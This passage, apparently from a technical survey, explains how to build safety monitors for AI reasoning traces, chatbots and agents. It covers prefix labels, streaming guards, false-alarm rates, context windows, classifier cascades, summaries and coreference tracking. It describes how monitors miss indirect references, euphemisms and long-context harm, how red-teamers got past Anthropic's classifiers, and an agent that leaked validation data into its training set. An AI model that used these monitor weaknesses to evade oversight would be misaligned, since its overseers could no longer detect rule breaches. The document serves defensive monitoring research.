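That question requires a different kind of training label. Prefix labelling marks a prefix, the text from the beginning up to some point, as harmful only if the harm has appeared by then. For example, "Rosa is the gardener" is labelled safe even if the trace later breaks the rule, and the label changes to harmful once the prefix includes "Send her the totals."

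Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) used such labels in *CompanionSafe* to train a guard for AI companions, chatbots that people treat as friends or partners. Their data are conversations, not reasoning traces. For each conversation that a language model had judged unsafe, they found the chatbot's first offending reply. They used the conversation up to the previous reply as a safe example and the conversation through the offending reply as an unsafe one, and discarded the rest. Of the unsafe seven-turn conversations, only 16% became unsafe at the first reply, and another 16% did so at the sixth or seventh.

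A guard trained on complete conversations had a false-alarm rate of 45.9%, and prefix labels reduced it to 27.1%. Liao and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that the detection rate also fell, from about 80% to 74%, but that balanced accuracy still rose from about 67% to 73%. A 27% false-alarm rate would be intolerable in most products, but the safe examples in this test were conversations about to go wrong, which are harder to judge than ordinary ones.

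Liao and colleagues change the label to harmful at the earliest reply that the judge cites as evidence. For indirect reference, a builder who borrows this method should instead change the label at the first point where the text so far is enough to establish the breach. In the estate example, a careful judge would cite both "Send her the totals" and the sentence that introduces Rosa, and the earlier of the two is harmless.

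In a reasoning trace, unlike in chat, an assistant can correct itself before anyone receives anything, so a monitor should be able to withdraw a flag. For example, the assistant may write "Rosa could have the totals. No, that breaks the rule, so they go to Dana". Annotators for Yeadon and colleagues followed a similar rule for physics. They did not count trying an approach and dropping it as an error, provided that the solution made no false claim along the way. *Kelp* (2025), a guard that checks model output as it streams, trains its scores on the principle that once a prefix is unsafe, later text should not make it safe again. That makes sense when a user has already read the harmful words.

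### Looking ahead

A guard on streamed output has to decide before it knows how the sentence ends. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, train one to forecast. Its target for a prefix is the expected harmfulness of the likely continuations:

V(prefix) = average harm score of the completed texts

To estimate this average, four language models write four continuations each, and a safety classifier scores all 16 completed texts. The assistant has not broken the rule when it has written only "Rosa is the gardener. Send her the". If four of the 16 continuations included "totals" and scored 1, and the others scored 0, the target would be 0.25.

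On 813 unsafe chatbot responses, the largest version of this guard raised an alarm by the end of the first harmful sentence in 92.6% of cases and missed 4.9% altogether. A guard of the same size from Alibaba's Qwen series, trained to recognise harm that has already appeared, raised an alarm by that point in 89.9% and missed 7.9%. But in 91% of the test cases the first harmful sentence was also the first sentence of the response, so the test provides little evidence about harm that develops late or depends on a link between distant passages.

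*FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one guard checks every token and a second stage runs only when that guard raises an alarm. The second stage predicts the text to come, reasons about the whole, and blocks the output only if it confirms the alarm. On four collections of sensitive but harmless requests, the system wrongly blocked 7.2% on average, compared with 28.7% without the second stage. The share of attacks that succeeded hardly changed, at 12.5% with the second stage and 12.0% without it. Since the second stage can only cancel alarms, it cannot catch a breach that the first stage misses, and a guard that reacts to alarming tokens will probably not react to a pronoun such as "her".

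### How false alarms add up

The 63% false-alarm rate for traces of a hundred passages, any one of which can flag the trace, comes from a simple formula. For harmless traces of n sentences, with an independent probability p of a false alarm on each, the rate is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The average trace in *HarmThoughts* has 56 sentences, so when p is 1%, the false-alarm rate for traces is about 43%. To keep that rate at 1%, p has to be 1 − 0.99^(1/56), or about 0.018%, which allows one false alarm in roughly 5,600 harmless sentences. A threshold that strict will also miss more harmful sentences.

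How many harmful traces a sentence-level monitor misses depends on the kind of harm. About 69% of the sentences in *HarmThoughts* have harmful labels, or about 38 in an average trace. A monitor with an independent 10% chance of catching each one would catch at least one in 98% of such traces. If a breach depends on the single sentence "Leave the blue folder on the bench until Friday", the same monitor would catch it only 10% of the time. Tests on openly harmful traces can therefore make a sentence-level monitor look much better than it would be on indirect ones.

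Real false alarms are not independent. The rate for traces still can't be lower than the rate for single sentences or higher than n times that rate, which gives a range of 1% to 56% in the example. When false alarms cluster, the rate for traces is lower than it would be if they were independent. Suppose they occur only in the tenth of harmless traces that deal with a sensitive subject, where the monitor wrongly flags 10% of sentences. The average over all sentences is still 1%, and the monitor flags only about 10% of harmless traces, but these include nearly every harmless trace on the sensitive subject. *TRACE* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, found this sort of pattern, with most false alarms coming from monitors that treated security vocabulary, such as "disarm", as a violation.

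One remedy is to require two alarms in a row, as Kavumba and colleagues do in most of their tests. Its effect also depends on clustering.

| A harmless trace is flagged after | Independent false alarms | False alarms only in a tenth of traces |
|---|---|---|
| one flagged sentence | 43% | 10% |
| two flagged sentences in a row | 0.5% | 4% |

Kavumba and colleagues judge a growing prefix after every token. Consecutive prefixes share nearly all their text, so a real breach is usually still there for the next verdict. With separate sentences, the rule would discard a breach that shows in only one of them. Judging prefixes avoids that loss and keeps most of the benefit.

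A builder can't calculate the false-alarm rate for traces from the rate for sentences without knowing how errors cluster, so the only safe course is to measure it on complete harmless traces. *HarmThoughts* has none, since it contains only traces that earlier annotators had labelled harmful or partly harmful. The measured rate can be unexpectedly high. An existing method that uses GPT-4o to check the facts in each step flagged 84% and 91% of the solutions in the same two sets of correct solutions on which Wang, Zhou and colleagues got rates of 2.1% and 5.8%.

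### Interrupting, locating and reviewing

The right unit depends on what happens after the monitor flags something. If the monitor has to interrupt, the unit should be the next thing the system can still prevent. For an agent, this is an action, such as sending a file, and *StepSafe* (2026) describes several monitors that judge each proposed action before the agent carries it out. For a chatbot, it is the next piece of text the user will see. In both cases, the monitor should judge the whole prefix, meaning everything up to that point, and be trained on labels for prefixes. Occasional checks are risky because 70% of the *HarmThoughts* traces that began to carry out a harmful task did so without any caution or excuse in the five sentences before.

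If the monitor has to show a reviewer where the problem is, sentences or short chunks are the better unit. The builder should run it only on traces that another check has already flagged, to limit false alarms on harmless ones. It should mark both the indirect reference and the earlier text it refers to, because a reviewer who sees only "Send her the totals" won't understand why it was flagged.

A monitor that reviews finished work should give one verdict on the whole trace, because most of the misses in *TRACE* involved risk spread over several steps. *SciTrace* (2026), a safety system for AI agents that do scientific work, judges complete sequences of tool use and detected 78.8% of the dangerous combinations that single-step monitors had missed. But a review of finished work may come too late to stop an action such as sending a file. An agent that can do serious damage therefore needs both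 a check before each action and a review of the whole trace, with separate thresholds.

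## Giving the monitor more context

Context widening, which lets a monitor read more of the surrounding text before it judges a passage, is the most direct remedy for indirect reference. It can be used whether the monitor checks each action or reviews a finished trace, but it takes more compute, and long inputs make many monitors less accurate. The table lists the main options, roughly from least to most compute.

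| What the monitor reads besides the passage | What it can usually identify | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| An overlap with the previous window | Pronouns with a nearby antecedent | Anything introduced before the overlap |
| The preceding turns or steps | Most pronouns, missing actions and recent descriptions | Private names and parts of a plan from further back |
| The request, together with the response | Anything the user introduced in the request, including private names | Things introduced in earlier exchanges, files or search results |
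| The whole transcript | Private names and plans spread over many passages | People and things identified only outside it |
| Facts from outside the transcript | Descriptions that now fit someone else, and references to things nobody wrote down | Whatever depends on a fact nobody supplied |

These options do little to help monitors catch euphemisms and paraphrases. The sentence "Let Rosa know what the columns add up to" already contains the evidence, so a monitor that misses it has failed to interpret the wording. More text can help a monitor choose between two meanings of a phrase, but it rarely enables the monitor to recognize a new one.

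### Overlapping windows

Suppose a monitor reads windows of w tokens, each overlapping the previous one by o tokens. A name and a pronoun at most o tokens apart always share a window. If they are d tokens apart, with d between o and w, it depends on where the boundaries happen to fall, and the chance that they share a window is:

(w − d)/(w − o)

NVIDIA's default windows are 250 tokens long and overlap by 50. A name and a pronoun 100 tokens apart fall in the same window 75% of the time, which drops to 50% when they are 150 tokens apart.

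With a window of w tokens and an overlap of o, the monitor processes each token w/(w − o) times on average, which is 1.25 with NVIDIA's settings. Guaranteeing a distance of 200 tokens with the same window size would raise that to 5. A window of 1,000 tokens with an overlap of 200 gives the same guarantee at the original 1.25. However, the monitor then has to wait for 800 new tokens before each verdict, which is fine for a review but too slow if it is supposed to interrupt.

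Before choosing an overlap, builders can measure how far pronouns usually are from the names they refer to in their own traces. No practical overlap will reliably connect "Rosa gets the seedlings" to an explanation of what the seedlings are several pages earlier.

### The preceding turns

The next step up is to give the monitor the last few messages of a conversation or, for an agent, the last few reasoning steps and the tool results between them. This is enough to resolve most references like "Do the same for her". People often rely on recent context in this way, as in the trivia questions that Brabant and colleagues labelled.

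In a 2020 experiment by Pavlopoulos and colleagues on moderating human comments, people with and without this context disagreed about 13 of the 20 comments that either group considered toxic. The context changed few verdicts overall, which at first suggested that it had little value, but that was because almost all the comments were harmless.

That fits the follow-up's point about context-sensitive posts. The share of all verdicts that context changes is therefore a poor measure of how much context helps a monitor. Builders would learn more from the cases that are harmful, or that a monitor flags either with or without context. The original experiment also gave people very little context. One previous comment can show what a pronoun refers to, but it will seldom introduce a private name.

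### The request together with the response

A user's request often contains what a monitor needs to interpret the reply. If the user writes "Call the totals the seedlings" and the assistant replies "Rosa has the seedlings now", a monitor that reads only the reply cannot tell that Rosa has the totals, so it cannot detect the breach.

Anthropic's safeguards against misuse of its chatbots show two ways of handling this. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described separate classifiers for the user's input and the model's output. They trained both on examples that a language model had generated from written lists of permitted and forbidden content. Because the output classifier never saw the input, they trained the input classifier to block requests that would make the answer impossible to understand on its own. In the estate, this would mean blocking "Call the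 totals the seedlings" before anyone had used the name. The defence then depends on detecting the nickname when the user introduces it, which is hard because people invent harmless nicknames all the time.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that attackers could still get past this design, partly by obtaining answers that looked harmless without the request. They replaced the separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which judges the output together with the input. It first checks the request, then checks each batch of the answer as the model writes it, together with the conversation so far. It needed no special training because they reused the input classifier.

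To test each system, Anthropic paid outside red-teamers to attack it. They looked for a single method that would extract answers to eight forbidden questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five questions and produced at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attackers' queries | Per million queries | Relative cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
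|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 19 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 9 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Cascade with an activation probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had less than half the old rate of vulnerabilities, but two is a very small number. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about 4.2 vulnerabilities. If they occur independently, the probability of finding two or fewer is:

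e^(−4.2) × (1 + 4.2 + 4.2²/2) ≈ 0.21

If the new classifier were no better than the old one, this result would still occur about 21% of the time. Allowing for uncertainty in the old rate, which is based on only 13 cases, raises this to about 25%. Real vulnerabilities are probably not independent, since one skilled attacker can find several, and this weakens the comparison further.

The three newer systems all read the request and response together. Combined, they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with about 18.6 expected at the old rate. A gap that large would occur by chance roughly 0.5% of the time if the old rate were exact, or 4% to 5% of the time after accounting for uncertainty in that rate. This is fairly good evidence that the newer systems are harder to beat, but it doesn't show that the extra context is the reason, because the later systems also used newer models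 and the last one added an activation probe.

Even the first comparison changes more than the context. The exchange classifier was a larger model than the old output classifier, which is why it cost about 50% more to run. Some of the improvement may come from the classifier's larger size. The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in the old test and Claude Opus 4 in the new one. Cunningham and colleagues think the difference in guarded models had little effect, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

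A cleaner test would run the same exchange classifier on recorded conversations, with the request visible in one condition and hidden in the other. Until someone publishes such a test, the best argument for reading the request and response together is simply that no classifier can interpret a private name without the text that introduces it. The extra context didn't increase false alarms, judging by the share of ordinary traffic that Anthropic's systems refused.

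All this evidence comes from chats with determined attackers. The equivalent for a reasoning trace is to show the monitor the user's task along with the trace. This will not help when the model learned who "her" is from a file it opened during the task.

### Saving the expensive reading for suspicious cases

A cascade uses two monitors to reduce the compute needed to give a monitor more context. In Anthropic's version, a small classifier screens every exchange and sends about 10% of them to a larger one, which makes the final decision. The small classifier can flag far more harmless exchanges than users would tolerate if each flag meant a refusal, because its flags only trigger a check by the larger one.

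If the small classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the large one costs c₂, and a fraction f of exchanges go to the large one, the average cost is:

c₁ + f × c₂

Anthropic's small classifier costs about a third as much as the large one, so when f is 10%, the small one accounts for about 77% of the spending. Doubling the cost of the large classifier, for example by giving it much more text, would raise the total by only about 23%.

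The cascade cost 5.4 times less than the single exchange classifier. A cheaper, updated large classifier accounted for a factor of three, so the cascade and the remaining changes contributed a factor of only about 1.8. The later version with the activation probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier and cost around 40 times less than the single exchange classifier.

As in FreoStream, the second stage cannot catch a breach that the first one misses, so the small first-stage classifier also needs enough context. Both of Anthropic's classifiers read the full exchange, and Cunningham and colleagues set the small one's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal test sets. Expert attackers outside the paid programme still found universal methods of getting past the cascade, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

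A builder could also escalate any passage that mentions an action covered by a rule without identifying the recipient. For the estate, this means sending every instruction about totals or hours to the larger monitor unless it names the person. Escalating every unclear pronoun would flag too many passages, because ordinary conversation is full of them.

### The whole transcript

Some references need everything, like the three scattered sentences about the blue folder.

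Reading the whole transcript once is practical, but rereading it at every check is not. Checking a 10,000-token trace after every 200 tokens, starting from the beginning each time, means processing 255,000 tokens. Caching avoids most of this work by storing the monitor's intermediate results, so the monitor processes each token only once. Cunningham and colleagues rely on caching to judge an answer as it grows. Caching works when new text is only added to the end of the monitor's input, not when a builder keeps rearranging or trimming that input.

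The more serious problem with adding context is lower accuracy. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short harmful and harmless texts inside Wikipedia filler and tested 15 guards on them, counting strict and loose settings of the same model separately. As the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the average detection rate fell from 73% to 23%. WildGuard's rate fell from 86% to almost zero, while that of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-SafeGuard fell only from 84% to 69%. The share of harmless texts that the guards passed barely changed on average, so a builder who tracks only false alarms would not notice the problem.

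Most of the loss came from dilution, meaning that the harmful text made up a smaller share of the input. When Chen and colleagues filled the space with copies of the harmful text, detection fell by 18 points, compared with 51 for harmless filler. They also examined six guards internally and measured attention, the weight a transformer gives to each earlier token. Attention to the harmful text when the guards made their decision fell by a factor of three to five. At 16,384 words, detection was also 31 points lower for harmful prompts in the middle of the input than for those at either end.

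Reasoning traces don't usually contain Wikipedia articles. Filler on the same subject as the harmful text caused a loss about 2 to 4 points smaller, so real traces might be a little easier to monitor. But the loss was still 41 points when Chen and colleagues used real chatbot conversations as filler, and 35 points when they used computer code.

Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) found in *Context Rot* that general language models also perform worse as their input gets longer, even on deliberately simple tasks. They work for Chroma, which sells a database for selecting text to show to models and so has a commercial interest in the conclusion. *Literature Review*, a published set of reading notes on the report, gives the result most relevant to indirect reference, which is that accuracy falls faster with length when the question and the relevant passage are less alike. A rule about "the gardener"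 and a sentence about "the woman who does the roses" are a poor match in this way.

Xu found that an average score can conceal large differences between monitors. In one version of the customer-data test, seven models received a second run of the same request, with the other customer's data changed, and a rule telling them to compare the answers. They averaged 90% on short exchanges. Xu then put the relevant value in the middle of artificial agent sessions of 2 to 64 turns. As the sessions got longer, five models stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. The other two lost up to 39 points, falling from nearly perfect to barely above chance, and their scores on short sessions didn't predict the drop.

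Xu's two failing models, from the Mistral and Qwen 2.5 families, are well behind current ones. A newer model may have no trouble with 64 turns, but it would be risky to assume so without checking, which is easy to do. The models also faced an obstacle besides length. Without the second run, a leak and a correct answer looked the same, so all the models stayed at about 50% at every length.

Splitting a long input into chunks reduces dilution, but it also removes context that a monitor needs to resolve indirect references. Chen and colleagues cut long inputs into chunks of 64 to 512 words and flagged the whole input if any chunk looked harmful. Their averages for six guards imply that chunking, with the chunk size adjusted to the input's length, raised the detection rate from about 53% to 84%. It also raised the false-alarm rate from 16.9% to 29.4%. On labelled reasoning traces padded with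 Wikipedia text, chunking raised the average F1 from 0.54 to 0.76.

Chunking works here because each harmful text is harmful by itself. With indirect references, it brings back all the problems of a local monitor. Chen and colleagues first run the guard on the complete input, accept the result if it flags something, and run it on chunks only if it doesn't. That order suits indirect reference too, because the guard can connect distant sentences in the first pass and catch plain statements it missed when it checks the chunks.

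Another of their experiments suggests that it is better to show the guard only the relevant text. On inputs of about 8,000 words or more, showing it only the harmful text raised detection from 48% to 70%. Showing it the same amount of random filler instead lowered detection to 24%, so shortening the input helps only if the relevant part is kept. For the estate, that part would be "Rosa is the gardener" and "Send her the totals", with the pages in between removed. Chen and colleagues knew which text to keep because they had put it there, but the builder of a real monitor has to find it.

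### Summaries

Many builders shorten long transcripts by having a model summarise them. *Stress Testing Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Against Covert Misalignment* (2026) describes a layered monitor that does this. The bottom layer reads the raw segments alongside the user's request, summarises each segment and gives it a suspicion score. The layers above read only summaries, which they merge into a single summary with a new score.

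Giving the monitor more context can improve detection. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested monitors on AI agents that operate a computer. Summarising each interaction and then combining the summaries raised the share of malicious tasks detected, and Claude 4 Sonnet gained more than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But that measure counts only malicious tasks, so a monitor can also score higher by flagging more tasks of every kind. The same paper found that letting the monitor read the agent's reasoning sometimes lowered detection slightly, probably because the monitor reasoned its way out of a correct judgment.

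A summary cannot add evidence about the transcript, so by the total variation bound, the best possible monitor of summaries is at most as accurate as the best one reading the full text. Summaries can still help real monitors that use the full text badly, but they hurt when the summariser drops something that later matters.

Indirect references are especially easy to lose in a summary. Suppose the assistant writes "Call the totals the seedlings" in one segment and "Rosa gets the seedlings" in another. A summariser might reduce the first segment to "The assistant chose working names for the files". That is accurate and reasonable, but it leaves out what the layer above needs to detect that Rosa received the totals. A good summary would also leave out dull details such as the location of the blue folder.

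An incorrect interpretation is worse than a missing detail. If the summariser wrongly takes "her" to mean Dana, it may write "The assistant sent Dana the totals". The layer above then receives a clear description of an action that complies with the rule, without the ambiguous pronoun that might have prompted a closer check.

Builders of AI agents face a similar problem because agents summarise their own long conversations to save space. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that runs such agents, lists instructions, decisions, attachments and measured facts as the hardest things to recover from a summary. It recommends restoring the user's words and the measured facts verbatim after each summary, and copying standing rules from their source. The same advice makes sense for a monitor, which should also receive the exact sentences that introduce people, assign roles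 or coin names. Verbatim text needs a size limit, and the guide warns that one huge paste can use it up.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a method that organises evidence from long software-engineering runs by what the agent did and how those actions relate, and links each item to its source. The method generally made monitors better at finding important decisions and the evidence for them, although they still had substantial room for improvement. In one case, the monitor detected that the agent had added samples to the training data and traced them back to the validation data, which developers keep separate so that they can test a model fairly. A monitor has to do much the same to follow the totals to Rosa through the blue folder. When something looks suspicious, the monitor can use the links to check the original wording instead of relying on someone else's interpretation.

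### Facts from outside the transcript

Even a complete transcript can lack a fact the monitor needs. If nothing in the assistant's trace shows that Dana has handed over the audit, the monitor must check the current staff list to detect that "Send Dana the totals" now breaks the rule.

In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, Choi and Kwon (2026) tested how much such information can matter. They wrote 24 scenarios for AI agents in which a normally cautious action becomes harmful because the situation has changed. In one, the agent logs a busy process on a file server and waits for a staff member to review it. Waiting is sensible if the process is a routine backup but disastrous if it is destroying the files.

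A pattern filter, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and a language model with a fixed company policy received only the proposed action, and none of them caught any of the 24 harmful actions. The guard with the fixed policy also wrongly blocked six of the 24 correct responses. A language model that also received the state of the world caught all 24 harmful actions and allowed all 24 correct responses. When another model replaced the one in this guard, it still caught all 24 harmful actions but blocked one correct response.

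The contrast is partly a result of the design. Choi and Kwon chose actions that look safe without the changed facts, then gave one guard those facts. They describe the contrast as an upper bound and don't claim that such cases are common. An agent's builder would have to know in advance which facts to supply, and most are much harder to guess than a staff list.

Supplying a fact also doesn't ensure that a model will use it. In a separate test on 351 ethical dilemmas, Choi and Kwon measured how often models that had chosen the safe action stuck with it after an update made it harmful. Seven models did so 25% of the time on average. The rate rose to 44% when the prompt described the update as unverified, and fell to 20% when the prompt told the models to work out the best action again from the current situation. A direct check of three models found that they correctly predicted the harm in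 85% of the cases where they had stuck with the old action. These results suggest that a builder should tell a monitor where each fact came from and ask it to apply the rule afresh, although the models in this test were choosing actions rather than monitoring.

Extra material can also cause errors when it is irrelevant to the verdict. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by adding harmless Wikipedia passages to harmful requests that five guards had already judged. The requests were still harmful, but the guards reversed about 11% of their verdicts. They also reversed about 8% of their verdicts on chatbot answers when the passages accompanied the request. The verdict went from right to wrong in 72% of the reversals on requests and in 64% of a hand-checked sample of the reversals on answers.

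One added passage caused most of the disruption, and adding up to nine more made little difference for most guards. Asking the guards to reason harder and warning them about the added passages both helped only marginally. It is therefore safer to give the monitor a short list of current facts that the rule depends on, such as who the auditor is today, than a folder of documents that might be relevant.

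## Tracking people, things and plans through the text

A monitor can find the relevant parts of a long text by entity tracking, which means working out what each passage refers to and keeping a running record of every person, thing and plan. The judging model then receives "Send her the totals" along with the fact that "her" means Rosa, the gardener.

### From sentences to a record

The monitor repeats five steps for each new passage:

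1. Find the expressions that refer to something, including pronouns, descriptions and places where the writer left words out.
2. Link each expression to its antecedent.
3. Add what the passage says to the record of each person, thing or plan involved, and note which sentence it came from.
4. Rewrite the passage so that a reader could understand it alone.
5. Judge the rewritten passage together with the record.

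For the estate trace that breaks the rule twice, the record grows like this:

| Sentence | Rewritten | Record for Rosa | Record for Dana | Breaches so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa is the gardener | unchanged | gardener | empty | 0 |
| Send her the totals | Send Rosa the totals | gardener; gets the totals | empty | 1 |
| Dana is the auditor | unchanged | gardener; gets the totals | auditor | 1 |
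| Send her the hours | Send Dana the hours | gardener; gets the totals | auditor; gets the hours | 2 |

When the same four sentences are in the order that keeps the rule, Dana ends up as the auditor who gets the totals and Rosa as the gardener who gets the hours. The final records differ, so a monitor that reads only those records can tell the two traces apart.

"Send Rosa the totals" still looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know Rosa's job, so the monitor needs the record as well as the rewritten sentence. The rewriter could also put the job into the sentence, as in "Send Rosa, the gardener, the totals". A local monitor can catch that with a one-sentence window, however much filler surrounds it. The rewriting moves information already in the trace to where a monitor with a short window can use it.

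A monitor needs records for things as well as people. In the blue folder example, no sentence contains a pronoun, so resolving pronouns doesn't help. But the folder's record has three entries: it contains the totals, Rosa takes it home on Fridays, and it stays on the bench until Friday. A monitor that reads those entries together can conclude that Rosa will get the totals. For a plan, the record would list the steps and who carries out each one.

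The record should keep old entries and their dates. If Dana hands the audit to someone else on Tuesday and the monitor overwrites the auditor's name, Monday's proper instruction to send Dana the totals will look like a breach. The monitor also has to correct old entries when a later sentence, such as "By 'her' I mean Rosa", shows that it chose the wrong antecedent.

### How programs link expressions

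A typical coreference system marks expressions that might refer to something, called mentions, and scores each one against the mentions before it. It links each mention to the highest-scoring earlier one, or to none if no score is high enough. Linked mentions form a chain that represents one person or thing.

A text with n mentions has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, a number that becomes hard to manage in long texts. *BookCoref* (Martinelli, Bonomo and colleagues, 2025) is a test built from whole novels. Its 50 automatically labelled books have about 19,500 character mentions each, or roughly 190 million pairs per book. Systems for long texts therefore process the text in windows, or keep a limited store of recent entities and discard the rest.

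The usual measure of accuracy, CoNLL F1, averages three scores that count correct links, mentions and entities in different ways. *Findings of the Fifth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (Novák, Konopík and colleagues, 2026) compared ten systems on 27 collections of text in 19 languages. The best specialised system scored 77.1, and the best fine-tuned language model scored 74.3. On the three English collections, the winner scored between 77 and 85. A prompted model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 46.2 overall, below the organisers' simple baseline of 54.5.

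Much of the loss in that last result came from the format of the task, so it is weaker evidence against prompted monitors than it looks. The model had to mark every mention in the text, and it marked the correct head word for only 54% of them. It also left out the unstated subjects that languages such as Czech and Spanish allow. A monitor only needs to identify who gets the totals, not label every "it" in a trace. Manikantan, Tapaswi and colleagues (2025) argue in *IdentifyMe* that the traditional output formats and scores don't fully capture what language models understand about reference, and they use multiple-choice questions instead.

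Long distances between mentions are a more serious problem. Martinelli and colleagues found that current systems do worse on whole books than on shorter documents, although training on their data raised scores by up to 20 points. They also cite an earlier system, designed for long texts, that scored only 36% on the whole of *Animal Farm*. In Tong and Wang's *NovelCR* (2025), where 85% of the English pairs span three or more sentences, the best systems did much worse than people.

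The 2026 results are more encouraging. Novák and colleagues sorted documents by the distance between an entity's first and last mentions. The winning system and the best language model held up as this distance grew, while another language model with nearly the same overall score lost about 15 points on the longest-range documents. The best language model labelled six sentences at a time, with an input limit of about 3,000 tokens, and passed its labelled text on to the next step. Carrying labels forward can evidently replace rereading the whole text, at least in novels, where characters' names recur often. A private name that the assistant introduces once and uses again forty pages later gives such a system much less help.

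The reasoning traces in *HarmThoughts* are much closer in length to a magazine article than to a novel, so the results on books matter mainly for agents that work for hours or days and produce very long transcripts.

### Wrong links are worse than missing ones

As with summaries, a mistake hides the problem, while a gap can at least prompt a closer look. If a coreference system wrongly links Dana and Rosa, it merges their chains into one woman who is both auditor and gardener, and the record can then be read as following the rule whatever she receives.

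Martinelli and colleagues designed their labelling method around the same concern. They start from a list of the book's characters and link every explicit mention, such as a name or a description, to someone on the list. They then use a language model to mark each link as right or wrong in its context, and delete those marked wrong. After that, a coreference system adds the pronouns and remaining descriptions, working in windows of up to 1,500 words. They favour precision at the start because a wrong link can spread through all the later steps, whereas a later step can often recover a missing one.

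Their method works for any long document that comes with a list of names, and people who build monitors often have one. The estate has a staff list, and a company has lists of accounts, projects and file names. Linking mentions to a known list also keeps the monitor from recording a third woman when the assistant calls Rosa "the woman who does the roses". But the list won't include names that the assistant makes up during the task, so the monitor must be able to add them.

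### Rewriting passages so that they stand alone

Two lines of research deal with the rewriting step. Chatbot researchers call it utterance rewriting. In *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Modelling with Utterance ReWriter*, Su, Shen and colleagues (2019) examined 2,000 Chinese social media conversations and found that about 70% of the messages referred to something earlier, left something out, or both. They then had people rewrite 20,000 such messages to spell out what was meant, and added 20,000 that needed no change. In a conversation about the footballer Messi, for example, "Who is the best, he or C. Ronaldo?" becomes "Who is the best, Messi or C. Ronaldo?"

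Their model writes each new message by copying words from either the conversation so far or the message itself. For each word, it calculates a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much it draws on each source. This design suits a monitor because a model that can only copy cannot introduce a name that does not appear in the text, though it can still copy the wrong one.

The model left 98% of the messages that needed no change as they were. When a change was needed, its rewrite matched the human version word for word 56% of the time. Exact matching is a harsh measure, since two rewrites with different wording can both be right. On resolving references alone, the model's precision was 93% and its recall 90%, so about one in fourteen of the references it resolved was wrong. These results are from chat in 2019, and a current language model would probably do better.

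Brabant and colleagues define a message as containing an omission if it is still incomplete after all its references have been resolved. A rewriter can therefore replace the pronouns and descriptions first, check whether the result makes sense alone, and fill in missing words only if it doesn't. "Rosa does too" contains a name and no pronoun, but it doesn't make sense alone, so the rewriter has to recover "gets the totals" from the earlier text.

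In research on documents, decontextualisation means rewriting a sentence so that it keeps its meaning but can be understood without its context. Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021), who give this definition in *Decontextualization*, collected human rewrites of Wikipedia sentences and trained models on them, partly to prepare text for other programs.

Decontextualisation is a stricter task than summarising. *Get the gist?* (2023) notes that common summarisation methods may ignore pronouns and omissions, which decontextualisation has to resolve. A rewriter also has to keep every sentence, including the dull ones. Like a summariser, it can still resolve a pronoun wrongly, so the monitor should be given the original sentence alongside the rewritten one. The rewriter should also be able to write "Send her (Rosa or Dana) the totals" when it can't tell who "her" refers to.

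### How errors build up

Suppose a trace has established that Rosa gets something, that the totals are called the seedlings, and that Rosa is the gardener. To judge "Do the same for her with the seedlings", the monitor must link "the same" to sending, "her" to Rosa, "the seedlings" to the totals, and Rosa to her job. If each link is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all four are right is:

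0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66

To get all four links right 95% of the time, a system would have to get each one right about 98.7% of the time. The winning system in the 2026 shared task recovered 82% of the links on the measure that counts links. At that rate, it would get all four right about 45% of the time (0.82⁴).

If four links are each right 90% of the time, all four could be right in anywhere from 60% to 90% of traces, depending on whether their errors fall in different traces or the same ones. Wrong links can also cancel out. If every error swaps Dana and Rosa, two errors restore the right answer, so with independent errors the verdict is correct with probability (1 + 0.8⁴)/2, or about 70%. None of these figures is high enough for a monitor that relies on the record alone.

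A monitor loses less if it keeps the alternatives instead of committing to one antecedent. Suppose it assigns a 90% probability to the last woman mentioned and 10% to the other, separately for each "her" in the two interleaved estate traces. In the trace that keeps the rule, there is no breach only if both pronouns mean the last woman mentioned, so the estimated probability of a breach is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. In the trace that breaks the rule, there is no breach only if both mean the other woman, so the estimate is 1 − 0.1², or 99%. Any threshold between those values separates the traces, even though every link is uncertain.

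If both introductions come before both instructions, and the monitor gives even odds on each "her", the estimated probability of a breach is 75%. The monitor should probably then hold the action and ask the assistant to name the recipient.

### Harmful fiction

The most direct test of coreference in harm detection, *Towards Harmful Erotic Content Detection through Coreference-Driven Contextual Analysis* (Okulska and Wiśnios, 2023), used Polish stories that professional moderators had sorted into harmful and harmless. Harmful stories usually differed from harmless ones in who the characters were, and this information tended to appear far from the sexual scenes.

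Their system uses a classifier to mark sexual sentences, then follows coreference chains from the people in those sentences to descriptions of them elsewhere. It flags the story if a chain contains a term from a list based on known harmful stories. A comparison system used the same classifier and list but looked for the terms only in the marked sentences. Okulska and Wiśnios also trained two ordinary classifiers on 308 complete texts. The false-alarm rates below come from a test set of 34 harmful and 130 harmless stories.

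| System | Detection rate | Precision | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked sentences only | 14% | 100% | 0% | 57% |
| Marked sentences and coreference chains | 80% | 70.5% | 9% | 86% |
| Longformer, a classifier for long texts | 82% | 49% | 22% | 80% |
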